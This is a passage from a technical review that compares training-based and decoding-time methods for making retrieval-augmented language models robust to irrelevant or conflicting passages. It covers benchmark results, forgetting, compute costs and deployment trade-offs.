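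Results on the other datasets depended on how unfamiliar the task was. On TopiOCQA, which asks questions in the middle of a conversation, training raised Llama-2-13B's score with a distractor from 22.0% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning without passages also raised its score with no passage from 32.8% to 44.6%, so part of the gain comes from learning to handle conversations. On MuSiQue, where an answer requires facts from several passages, the trained model scored only 14.7% with distractors.

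LoRA offered uneven protection. After training on correct passages only, Llama-2-13B kept 40.5% on AmbigQA with a distractor, but Llama-2-7B fell to 8.4%.

### Fine-tuning that backfired

In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Noise* that fine-tuning on noisy text usually made models less robust. Their test, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing benchmarks: three for RAG, three for reasoning, three for alignment (such as whether a model shows social bias) and two for using software tools. Models answer 2,766 questions, each in four versions. One version is clean, and the other three each add a random document, an unrelated chat history or a distractor that resembles the question. The RAG benchmarks came with their own distractors, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote new ones for the reasoning and alignment questions.

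Distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall score from 77.8 to 48.0, a relative drop of 38.3%. That score is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest results. An ordinary average of the same results falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or 29%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reported drop of 80.6% becomes 45% with an ordinary average. Much of that difference comes from one tool-use score that fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

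The effect of distractors on RAG varied between benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG and from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on SealQA. Random documents lowered its score by no more than 3 points on any of the three. Without distractors, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored lower than Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks, but with them it scored higher on two, reaching 72.4% on MultihopRAG and 64.3% on MuSiQue. A model's score without distractors is therefore a poor guide to its score with them.

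Lee and colleagues then tried to make three smaller models more robust. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from general material including mathematics, code, science and conversation, and added irrelevant text to many examples. They used it for SFT and for two versions of GRPO. One version rewarded only correct answers, and the other added a "rationale-aware reward" (RARE) for picking out the useful source. They also tested a special prompt without training.

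The table gives the ordinary average of the three RAG benchmarks.

| Model | Added text | No fix | Prompt | SFT | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 58.2 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distractor | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 49.4 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distractor | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
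| Qwen3-30B | Random document | 56.4 | 59.1 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Distractor | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

SFT lowered the RAG average in every row, by as much as 26 points. It also lowered Qwen3-30B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 60.1% to 38.4% with a random document in the prompt. Getting worse at choosing sources should not by itself cause such a large drop in mathematics, so the training probably damaged the model's reasoning more broadly. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material erases earlier abilities. The 8-billion-parameter model was a partial exception because, with distractors, SFT improved its reasoning and alignment scores, though not its RAG average.

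### Why the two studies disagree

Shen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree partly because they use different baselines. The earlier study's large improvements are over models trained only on correct passages. The later study compares against untrained models, and by that comparison the stronger models in the earlier study gained little on AmbigQA too.

The training data also matched the test much more closely in the earlier study, where a model trained on AmbigQA was tested on other AmbigQA questions, with distractors chosen in the same way. NoisyInstruct covers many subjects, and its questions have little in common with those in NoisyBench. Training on HotpotQA gave Llama-3-8B only about a fifth of the exact-match gain that training on matching data did. Poor transfer can therefore explain a weak result on unfamiliar tests, but not a large loss.

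Training could do more damage to the models in the 2026 study because they write out long chains of reasoning, which many NoisyBench questions depend on, whereas the 2023 chat models answered in fewer than ten words. Length may have added to the problem. In the earlier study, prompts had at most 1,024 tokens in both training and testing. The later study cut SFT examples off at 8,192 tokens, but most of its test distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

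Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Shen and colleagues tried about a dozen rates for each run and kept the best result. They found that updating all the weights of a 7- or 13-billion-parameter model required rates of around one millionth, and Ding's team used one millionth. Lee and colleagues used one millionth for reinforcement learning but ten times that for SFT. If their SFT updated all the weights, as seems likely, the higher rate may have caused some of the forgetting that they attribute to SFT in general.

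None of these studies changes one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The safest reading is that SFT works best when its examples closely resemble the questions the system will receive, and that operators should compare the fine-tuned model with the model before SFT.

### Rewarding the source as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning did less damage than SFT in these tests. With only the answer reward, changes in the table's RAG averages ranged from −4.8 to +3.4 points, except for the 8-billion-parameter model with distractors, which gained 17.7. RARE added a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the response. A judge model compared this part with the correct source and scored it 1 or 0.

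This can help with a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Suppose that the prompt contains the list of Argentina's wins and the match report, and that all five sampled answers are "Three". Two of the five quote the list and three quote the report. The answer reward is 1 for every response, so every advantage is 0. If the two rewards simply add up, the totals are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is then 1.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the advantages are

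- responses that quote the list: (2 − 1.4) / 0.49 = +1.22
- responses that quote the report: (1 − 1.4) / 0.49 = −0.82

The same applies when every answer is wrong but some responses quote the right source. Lee and colleagues found that training with RARE steadily reduced the share of responses in which a distractor confused the model's reasoning.

For RAG, RARE usually gave modest gains over the untrained model. With random documents, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than before training, while the other two models gained 1.5 to 5.1 points. With distractors, the two Qwen models gained 3.2 and 4.9 points. The 8-billion-parameter model with distractors was again the large exception, rising from 26.0% to 45.0% on MultihopRAG and from 8.1% to 30.3% on MuSiQue. But training it with the answer reward alone worked even better, reaching 47.0% and 34.3%. For Qwen3-30B with distractors, the special prompt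 helped almost as much as RARE and required no training.

The gains were larger in reasoning and tool use. With random documents, Qwen3-4B's average on the three reasoning benchmarks rose from 20.5% to 31.6%, and its tool-use average rose from 33.6% to 40.0%. The published overall score for that run, 55.5, cannot be right, because the harmonic mean of its 11 benchmark scores is about 44.6. The corrected score is still higher than the untrained model's 35.7.

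The starting scores for the Qwen models are also a reason for caution. In the main benchmark results, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the AIME problems with a random document in the prompt. In the training comparison, it starts at 18.7% and reaches 28.8% with RARE. The two sets of results must come from different versions or settings of the model, so RARE may have restored some ability that a better setup already had.

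### Do stronger models still need training?

Stronger models tend to resist irrelevant text better, but size alone helps only to a limited extent. Lee and colleagues ran NoisyBench on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Performance improved most between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion performed almost identically.

Longer reasoning did not help either. The same team generated five responses to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained a distractor, the longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark they tested this way. Because the comparison was between responses to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

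Ordinary search results are usually less damaging than NoisyBench's distractors. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models between 5 and 100 passages retrieved from Wikipedia, without editing them or retraining the models. They measured how often three things held:

- the answer with passages was at least as good as the answer without them
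- adding more passages did not make it worse
- changing the order of the passages made little difference

Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Larger models sometimes did worse on the first measure. They answer more questions correctly without retrieved passages, so there are more correct answers that bad passages can change to wrong ones.

The first measure can overstate how well a model does, because a question that the model gets wrong both with and without passages counts as a success. A model that knew nothing would score 100%. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own and scores 86% on this measure, it has lost 14 of every 60 correct answers when given passages, or nearly a quarter. Mistral Large failed to preserve its own performance on roughly 14% of questions. Cao and colleagues calculate that preventing every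 such loss would raise its accuracy by 12 points. That is the most that training could recover for this model by protecting answers it already knows, and no real method would recover all of it.

Ding's team suggests that newer models need less elaborate training because their confidence better indicates whether they are right. On HotpotQA, untrained Llama-2-7B gave the tokens of its wrong answers a higher average probability than those of its correct answers (95.8% against 93.8%). Untrained Llama-3-8B gave its correct answers the higher probability (97.5% against 91.3%). Training on random passages still widened that gap from 6.2 to 12.8 points, so simple training helped even the newer model.

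A training method that works on one model can also fail on a newer one. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tests Context-DPO, which trains models to follow passages that contradict their memory. On the single-fact ConFiQA questions, Context-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact match from 49.0% to 76.7%, but Qwen3-8B's went from 64.2% to 63.9%. None of the ten scores reported for Qwen3-8B moved by more than 0.3 points, which suggests that the training barely changed the model. CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning on synthetic questions, raised Qwen3-8B's exact match to 86.5%, so the model still had room to improve, and the failure seems specific to Context-DPO or its settings.

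The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025. They include Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b, both used without retraining, and retrained versions of Qwen3. The comparisons don't show how much training would help the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the model forgets

Training for RAG can also weaken abilities unrelated to using passages. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark that includes questions the passages can't answer. They measured forgetting with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. CRAG gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. CRAG results here are averages of these scores, shown as percentages.

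| Model size (parameters) | CRAG before | CRAG after LoRA | IFEval before | IFEval after LoRA | IFEval after LoRA with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −46.8 | 6.4 | 61.4% | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| 7 billion | −13.1 | 8.8 | 71.9% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | −26.3 | 14.3 | 79.7% | 45.8% | 67.5% |
| 32 billion | −40.9 | 18.0 | 77.5% | 60.8% | 75.6% |
| 72 billion | −20.3 | 19.9 | 83.7% | 52.9% | 62.9% |

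Here the larger models still gained a great deal from training. Before training, they often gave wrong answers to questions they should have declined. Some of the gain is easy to achieve. A model that declined every question would score 0, which alone would account for half of the 72-billion-parameter model's 40-point improvement. The larger models also forgot at least as much as the smaller ones. The 72-billion-parameter model lost 31 points on IFEval, more than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models did.

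Most of the loss was in following instructions, and much less was in factual knowledge. After LoRA training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 74.2% to 73.7%. Longer training prompts made the forgetting worse, which is a particular problem for RAG. As the average prompt grew from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the model's IFEval score after training fell from 58.2% to 50.3%.

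Training on one RAG dataset can also make a model worse at another. After training on CRAG, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 fell from 66.1% to 51.6% on OmniEval, a test of RAG in finance, and from 66.8% to 59.7% on BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. Both scores stayed within about half a point of their starting values when Huang and colleagues trained on RAG-Instruct instead. However, training on RAG-Instruct raised the CRAG score only to −7.2, and updating all the weights on the same data cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 79.9% to 46.3%. With LoRA, the HumanEval score was 76.8%.

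Their method, SelfAug, tries to limit forgetting without any extra training data. A language model predicts the next token at every position in its input, including the question and passages, but SFT normally uses only the predictions for the target answer. SelfAug also compares the predictions across the prompt with those of the original model and penalises any difference:

total loss = SFT loss + alpha × D

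D = sum of q(y) × log [q(y) / o(y)]

q(y) is the probability the model in training gives token y, and o(y) is the probability the original model gives it. This alpha is unrelated to the one in contrastive decoding, and Huang and colleagues usually set it to 0.5. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words 50% each, and the model in training gives them 90% and 10%. D is then about 0.37, which adds about 0.18 to the loss. The penalty never applies to the answer, so the model can still learn new answers while its predictions on the prompt stay close to the original model's.

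SelfAug reduced forgetting at every model size without lowering the CRAG score, but the 72-billion-parameter model still lost 21 points on IFEval. The 7-billion-parameter model's finance score recovered to 57.3%, about 9 points below where it started, and its biomedical score recovered to 65.0%.

Forgetting also depends on the model family. The same CRAG training lowered Llama-3-8B's IFEval score by 4.9 points, compared with 23.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, Llama's CRAG score rose from −8.2 to exactly 0.0, the same score it would have received for declining every question.

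## What does each approach cost?

A training-based fix uses a lot of computing once, up front. A decoding-time fix needs little preparation but adds computing to every answer. Which one uses less computing overall depends mainly on how many questions the system will answer and how long the passages and answers are.

### Two prices for the same method

Published figures for contrastive decoding seem inconsistent. Kim and colleagues, who designed ACD, say that CAD and ACD both require twice as much computation at inference as greedy decoding. In the *Accept or Repair* tests, Lee and colleagues found that CAD processed only 1.18 times as many tokens as plain sampling.

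Both figures can be right because they count different things. CAD's second stream doubles the work of writing the answer, but it never reads the passage, which in RAG is usually much longer than the question. For a passage of c tokens, a question of q tokens and an answer of a tokens,

token ratio = 1 + (q + a) / (c + q + a)

The table uses a passage of 1,000 tokens and a question of 30, and leaves out any instructions in the prompt.

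| Answer length | Tokens in the with-passage stream | Tokens in the no-passage stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1,040 | 40 | 1.04 |
| 500 tokens | 1,530 | 530 | 1.35 |

The ratio approaches 2 as the answer gets longer, but with this passage it reaches 1.9 only when the answer is about 9,000 tokens long. Lee and colleagues' models answered in a few words and still had a ratio of 1.18, probably because the passages were shorter than 1,000 tokens. Their no-passage prompts also contained instructions and, for FaithEval, the answer options.

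### Contrasts that read more text

The saving disappears when the other stream also includes a passage. Random-passage contrast processed 2.00 times as many tokens as plain sampling, and Instructive Decoding, which repeats the real passage with an instruction to ignore it, processed 2.01 times as many. FCD includes a passage in all three of its streams, so it should process about three times as many.

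The irrelevant-passage method from Zhao and colleagues also has three streams, and Kim and colleagues estimate that it needs three times as much computation as greedy decoding. But one of those streams has no passage. If the other two each have a 1,000-token passage and the answer is 10 tokens long, the total is 1,040 + 1,040 + 40 tokens, or 2.04 times as many as in ordinary decoding.

*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs a similar amount of computation and can also decline to answer. It combines a prompt without the passage, one with it, and one with both the passage and an instruction to abstain if the model lacks the knowledge. The model therefore processes the passage twice. The method also uses prompts filled with placeholder text to calibrate its measure of uncertainty.

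Zhao and colleagues' method can use the same irrelevant passage for every question. If that passage comes before the question in the prompt, a server can compute its key-value cache once and reuse it. The extra stream then has to process only the question and the answer, as in CAD, although each decoding step still reads the stored cache.

Instructive Decoding, as Lee and colleagues ran it, can't reuse a cache this way because the instruction comes before the passage. Each token's cache entry depends on everything before it, so the two streams need separate caches. Moving the instruction after the passage would let the streams share most of the work, but an operator would have to retest accuracy with the new prompt.

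DCCD needs the most streams, n + 1 for n documents. Counting its yes-or-no question about each one, every document goes through the model three times. Suppose the 1,000 tokens of text are five documents of 200 tokens each. For a 10-token answer, DCCD processes

1,040 + 5 × 240 + 5 × 230 = 3,390 tokens

or about 3.3 times the ordinary amount, without counting the wording of the yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues also describe a cheaper version that picks the best and worst documents once, at the start, and then needs only three streams however many documents there are.

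### Tokens are not seconds

A token count approximates how much arithmetic the model does. Operators also care about latency (how long one user waits), throughput (how much text the server produces per second for all users) and memory, which can change by different amounts.

The next table gives times on two Nvidia data-center GPUs, the A100 and the newer H100. Lee and colleagues measured the times in the first two rows, and Li and colleagues measured the rest.

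| Method | Model and hardware | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Qwen3-8B, A100 | 1.32 |
| Accept-or-Repair | Qwen3-8B, A100 | 1.30 |
| CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA (average) | Qwen3.5-2B, H100 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| DCCD, 5 documents | Qwen3.5-2B, H100 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| DCCD, 10 documents | Qwen3.5-2B, H100 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The H100 ranges cover five question sets. Li and colleagues timed 20 questions per setting and estimate a sampling error of about 10%, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. On DRQA, ordinary decoding with ten documents took about 1.5 seconds per question and DCCD took about 3.7 seconds.

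With ten documents, DCCD runs 11 streams but takes at most 2.5 times as long, because the GPU processes the streams as one batch. For each new token, it reads all the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. At 2 bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB. A no-passage stream of 40 tokens adds only about 12 MiB to each read, based on the cache size worked out earlier for Llama 3.1.

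That advantage shrinks on a busy server, which fills its batches with questions from other users. If the server can run 64 streams at once, it can answer 64 questions with ordinary decoding but only 32 with CAD. Kim and colleagues' figure of twice the computation is then a better guide to the writing phase than the measured latency.

If memory runs out first, the loss is smaller. Suppose a server has 40 GiB free for the caches of that 70-billion-parameter model. With the 1,000-token passage and 500-token answers, it has room for 85 questions at a time with ordinary decoding and 63 with CAD, the same 1.35 ratio as before.

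Some published timings also depend on how the researchers wrote their code. By default, Li and colleagues' software runs every stream for almost every method, including streams the method doesn't use, so ordinary decoding takes about as long as a method that needs a stream for each document. For the timings above, they turned off the unused streams.

### Uneven waits with Accept-or-Repair

AoR processed 1.71 times as many tokens as plain sampling, compared with 1.18 times for CAD, yet AoR and CAD took about the same time on the A100. The token and time measurements used different questions. The token count includes FaithEval, where most answers fail AoR's text check and trigger repairs. Lee and colleagues measured time only on the ordinary passages, where AoR accepts 82% to 86% of first answers and stops.

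AoR's delay also varies widely between users. If 84% of questions finish in the normal time, the other 16% must take almost three times as long to produce the average of 1.30. CAD's delay is more even. AoR has to finish and check an answer before showing any of it, which matters little for a name or a date but would be noticeable for a long answer.

Extra tokens don't improve answers by themselves. Taking a majority vote among three ordinary samples tripled the token count but raised the average score by only about 0.2 points. The strict prompt increased the token count by 3%.

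No-Worse CAD must run both streams before it can choose between them, even though it usually uses the logits from only one. Tao and Agrawal timed it on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and found that it took between 0.88 and 1.01 times as long per token as the contrastive method it was added to. The choosing step therefore adds little time, but these ratios don't compare the method with ordinary decoding. To speed up the step, Tao and Agrawal compare the two distributions using only the 50 most likely tokens from each. In a check on 784 generated tokens, this shortcut changed none of the first gate's decisions.

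### Single-stream methods and long prompts

Methods that use a model's intermediate layers avoid a second stream but still add computation. Sun and colleagues compared their method, LFD, with ordinary decoding and with DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with another layer's. They also lengthened the prompt with irrelevant documents.

| Method | Prompt length (tokens) | Latency | Throughput | Memory |
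|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 239 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoLa | 239 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| LFD | 239 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary decoding, 4 documents added | 958 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 3.97 |
| Ordinary decoding, 12 documents added | 2,396 | 3.07 | 0.38 | 9.91 |

LFD's latency is about the same as CAD's in the other tests, so using one stream doesn't always make a method faster. The memory increase is only 59 MB, though it looks large against the baseline of 144 MB. That baseline must exclude the model's weights, because a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight.

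Prompt length affected speed much more than either method did. Adding four irrelevant documents slowed ordinary decoding by 74%, roughly three times LFD's slowdown. Removing a few irrelevant documents before generation may save more time than a decoding fix adds.

### What a training run costs

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight A800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's A100. Training took 7.3 hours with GRPO (about 58 GPU-hours) and 8.6 hours with their own method, ReCon (about 69 GPU-hours). ReCon took longer because it samples extra answers when the model is learning to handle one type of knowledge conflict more slowly than another.

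One reason for using several GPUs is memory. A common setup for updating all the weights needs 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an A800. GRPO also needs memory for a frozen reference copy of the model and for generating sample answers.

Supervised fine-tuning can be much cheaper, as Yoran and colleagues' short QLoRA runs show.

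At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the ReCon run costs less than $140, but the surrounding work, including building the training set, can easily cost more. Ma and colleagues first had each base model answer the training questions without any documents. For questions the model answered correctly, they added false documents, sometimes with a correct one. For questions it answered wrongly, they always included a correct document. Because different models answer different questions correctly, a training set built for one doesn't fit another.

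Tuning adds more runs. Ma and colleagues tested 14 combinations of ReCon's three main settings, which would have taken about 960 GPU-hours in total if each test took as long as the reported run. An operator could probably skip some of these tests, because changing the threshold that triggers extra sampling moved the F1 score by less than a point. However, a poor choice of how to pick failed attempts for resampling lowered it by almost 5 points.

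Decoding-time fixes also need tuning, but each trial only requires the model to answer a set of questions. Lee and colleagues tested four alpha values for CAD, each on 1,000 development questions (200 from each of five tests). At about one second per question, this takes a little over an hour per model on one GPU.

Both approaches need a fresh evaluation each time the base model changes. The operator has to retune alpha for CAD, while for training they may have to rebuild the data, repeat the run and check what the new model has forgotten.

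### How many questions before training pays off?

Suppose that a trained model and a decoding-time fix give equally good answers, and that the trained model takes no longer per answer than the original. Training then saves the extra time that the decoding fix would have used on each question:

break-even number of questions = training cost / extra cost per question

The ReCon run used 69 GPU-hours, or 248,400 GPU-seconds. If an ordinary answer takes 0.5 GPU-seconds and the decoding fix adds 18%, each question takes an extra 0.09 GPU-seconds. The two approaches then break even at 248,400 / 0.09, or about 2.8 million questions. If the fix doubles the compute per answer, they break even at about 0.5 million.

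The table extends this to other cases. The first row assumes a fine-tuning run of 4 GPU-hours, and the last includes all 14 ReCon runs.

| Training cost | Fix adds 4% | Fix adds 18% | Fix adds 35% | Fix adds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPU-hours | 720,000 | 160,000 | 82,000 | 29,000 |
| 69 GPU-hours | 12 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 million | 500,000 |
| 963 GPU-hours | 173 million | 39 million | 20 million | 6.9 million |

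A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach 500,000 questions in 50 days and 2.8 million in about nine months. If it replaced its base model every six months, the 69-GPU-hour training run would use less compute overall than a decoding-time fix that doubles the compute per question, but more than one that adds 18%.

These numbers exclude staff time, data and evaluation, all of which raise the break-even point. They are also based on a GPU-second having the same value in training and in use, even if the hardware differs. A server that batches many users' questions may use far less than 0.5 GPU-seconds per question. At 0.05, every number in the table would be ten times as large. If the GPUs would otherwise sit idle, the second stream costs almost nothing but adds some waiting time.

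### When the trained model writes more

A trained model can still be much slower to run if it writes out its reasoning before the answer. Ma and colleagues prompt their model to do this, and its response can be up to 512 tokens long. Suppose it writes 300 tokens where a model without reasoning would write 10. Including the 1,000-token passage, the total number of tokens rises by less than 30%, but the model needs 30 times as many decode steps. At a hypothetical 20 milliseconds per step, writing the response takes 6 seconds instead of 0.2.

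The break-even formula then needs another term:

break-even number of questions = training cost / (extra cost of the decoding fix − extra cost of the trained model)

Training can save time overall only if the trained model adds less time per question than the decoding fix would. Here the trained model adds 5.8 seconds per question, while the decoding fix in the earlier example added 0.09 seconds.

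However, the reasoning comes partly from the prompt, and the untrained model would also write more if given the same instruction. CAD would then need its second stream for all 300 steps. A fair comparison would use the same prompt for both models and measure how much each writes. Besides avoiding the second stream, training on short reference answers can shorten the output, which saves time on every question.

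### Who can use each method?

Operators can use CAD and related methods only if they have access to the logits for every token in the vocabulary, from both streams, at every step. Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with and without passages, but couldn't run contrastive decoding on them because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the logits.

An interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens doesn't provide enough information for exact CAD. On the Irish independence question, for example, "1971" might appear in the list when the model has the passage but not when it answers from memory. The operator would then have to guess how much the passage had raised the probability of "1971".

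Complete logits are awkward to send because they are large. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the logits for each generated token take about 257 KB per stream at 2 bytes per number. A 500-token answer with two streams therefore produces about 257 MB.

The operator would also have to choose each token and send it back to both streams. If every step needs a new request with the full prompt, a 10-token answer to the example question uses about 10,700 input tokens instead of 1,030, and a 500-token answer uses about 780,000. Discounts for repeated prompts could lower the bill, but the user would still have to wait for 500 rounds of requests for the longer answer.

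Someone limited to text output can still check answers. Lee and colleagues tested a version of AoR that replaces the contrastive repairs with new samples from the strict prompt, which requires only ordinary requests for short free-form answers. On NQ-Swap, this version gained 4.2 points over plain sampling, about half the 8.3 points that AoR gained with contrastive repairs. Using the strict prompt for every question gained 3.4 points and cost much less, so the check adds little to faithfulness in this version, but it has the advantage of leaving supported answers alone.

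Training needs either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. A service that accepts only questions and target answers is enough for ordinary SFT, including training on a mix of good and bad passages, but not for methods that change the loss, such as RAAT, which penalizes uneven performance, or SelfAug, which penalizes drift from the original model. DPO needs a service that accepts pairs of answers, and GRPO needs one that can sample answers and score them during training. Providers change these options and the models they cover, so an operator has to check what is available for the exact model before choosing a method.

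### Fitting a method into a server

A decoding-time fix can be hard to deploy even with access to the weights. Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran their experiments with Hugging Face's Transformers, a library that gives researchers direct access to the logits. A production server must also synchronize the two streams for each question while it serves other users. Server software that lets operators edit the logits of one request at a time isn't enough by itself, because CAD needs the logits of another request at the same moment.

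Single-stream methods avoid the pairing problem but need access to the model's internals. Many fast attention implementations, for instance, never store the attention weights that DAGCD uses. Adding DAGCD or LFD may therefore mean changing the model code or slowing the server.

A fine-tuned model usually needs no such changes. Once the operator has merged any LoRA weights into the base model, the server can load the new model in place of the old one.

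## Which does better when both are tested on the same questions?

Neither approach is consistently better. In the broadest comparison so far, fine-tuning worked better on base models, which have only learned to continue text, while a decoding-time rule worked better on instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. Other studies have found larger advantages for trained models, but mostly on material that resembled their training data.

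### Seven techniques in one benchmark

CUB, the benchmark from Hagström and colleagues, compares seven techniques:

- Fine-tuning with LoRA on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, false and missing passages.
- ACD, the decoding rule that can fall back on the model's memory.
- COIECD, the decoding rule that strengthens the passage when it detects a conflict.
- A tuned prompt, chosen from about a dozen candidates for each model and dataset.
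- A "multi-agent" procedure, in which the model judges whether the passage is relevant, checks its own answer against it and revises if necessary.
- Two versions of PH3, which switches off selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) so that the model relies more on the passage or more on its memory.

Six of the 11 models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other five are GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Hagström and colleagues accessed the last three through an API, so they tested only the two prompt-based techniques on them.

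The questions come from three datasets. CounterFact has one-line facts for the model to complete, NQ pairs search questions with Wikipedia passages, and DRUID has claims to check against evidence from the web. Each dataset has "gold" passages that support the correct answer, "conflicting" passages that support a different one, and irrelevant passages.

CUB's main score is 1 or 0 for each question and depends only on the first token of the answer. With a gold or conflicting passage, the model scores 1 if it gives the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it scores 1 if it repeats the answer it gave without any passage.

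For example, Qwen2.5-7B answers "Canada" from memory when asked for the filming location of the TV series *The Crossing*. When given a correct passage that names British Columbia, the model begins its answer with "British" and scores 1. When given an edited passage that names New York City, it begins with "New" and also scores 1. When given an irrelevant passage, a table of production details with no filming location, it answers "Information" and scores 0, and ACD gives the same result. The multi-agent procedure keeps "Canada" and scores 1.

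Hagström and colleagues average a model's scores on gold and conflicting passages to measure faithfulness, and use its score on irrelevant passages to measure robustness. The robustness score also rewards a model for repeating a wrong answer from memory, so a model that ignored every passage would score 100%.

### Fine-tuning and ACD on Natural Questions

This table shows the average score over the three types of passage on NQ.

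| Qwen2.5 model | No fix | Tuned prompt | Fine-tuning | COIECD | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 35.8% | 51.1% | 48.8% | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B base | 54.2% | 57.5% | 62.4% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| 32B base | 61.2% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 53.7% | 52.5% | 46.3% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 57.4% | 57.2% | 53.5% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 64.2% |

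Fine-tuning improved all three base models and made all three instruction-tuned models worse. ACD improved all six by 1.9 to 7.1 points. These results favour ACD for most RAG systems, which use instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning can still be an alternative to a larger model, since the fine-tuned 7B base model scored slightly higher than the unmodified 32B one.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning hurt the instruction-tuned models. They lost 10 to 19 points on gold passages, where they only had to find the answer. Forgetting may partly explain this. Because CUB checks only the first token, a model that no longer follows the instruction to give just the answer would lose points even if it had understood the passage.

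For the smallest base model, the tuned prompt beat fine-tuning. Much of fine-tuning's 13-point gain there was therefore available without changing any weights.

The averages don't show the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Among the best combinations of model and technique on NQ, the fine-tuned 32B base model scored higher for faithfulness than the instruction-tuned 32B model with ACD (74.22% against 67.66%) but lower for robustness (46.28% against 57.35%). These two results come from different starting models, so the next table separates results by starting model.

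| Qwen2.5-32B | Fix | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 72.0% | 39.7% |
| Base | Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Base | ACD | 65.9% | 57.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 70.7% | 43.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuning | 68.3% | 42.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | ACD | 67.7% | 57.4% |

On the base model, fine-tuning modestly improved both robustness and faithfulness, while ACD raised robustness by about 18 points but lowered faithfulness by 6. On the instruction-tuned model, ACD raised robustness by nearly 14 points and lowered faithfulness by 3, while fine-tuning lowered both.

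Hagström and colleagues also scored the same answers against the real-world truth, so answers that followed an edited passage counted as wrong. By that measure, ACD beat fine-tuning on the 32B base model too, 53.5% to 51.9%. The instruction-tuned 32B model with ACD reached 57.0%, the highest NQ accuracy in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% on its own and 55.8% with the multi-agent procedure.

The multi-agent procedure did well when the passage was irrelevant. It raised GPT-4.1's robustness on NQ from 52.2% to 76.0%, and the model's average CUB score from 63.5% to 68.0%. On the instruction-tuned 7B model, the procedure averaged 63.9%, compared with 61.0% for ACD. It needs neither logits nor training, but it calls the model several times per question.

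### Larger gains on simpler tests

No technique did best on all three types of passage. On NQ and DRUID, most techniques scored about the same as ordinary decoding when averaged over models and passage types. The gains looked much larger on CounterFact, whose passages average 46 characters, compared with 1,810 for NQ. This table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, the base model, followed conflicting passages.

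| Fix | CounterFact | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Tuned prompt | 100.0% | 66.9% |
| COIECD | 96.5% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.4% | 69.2% |
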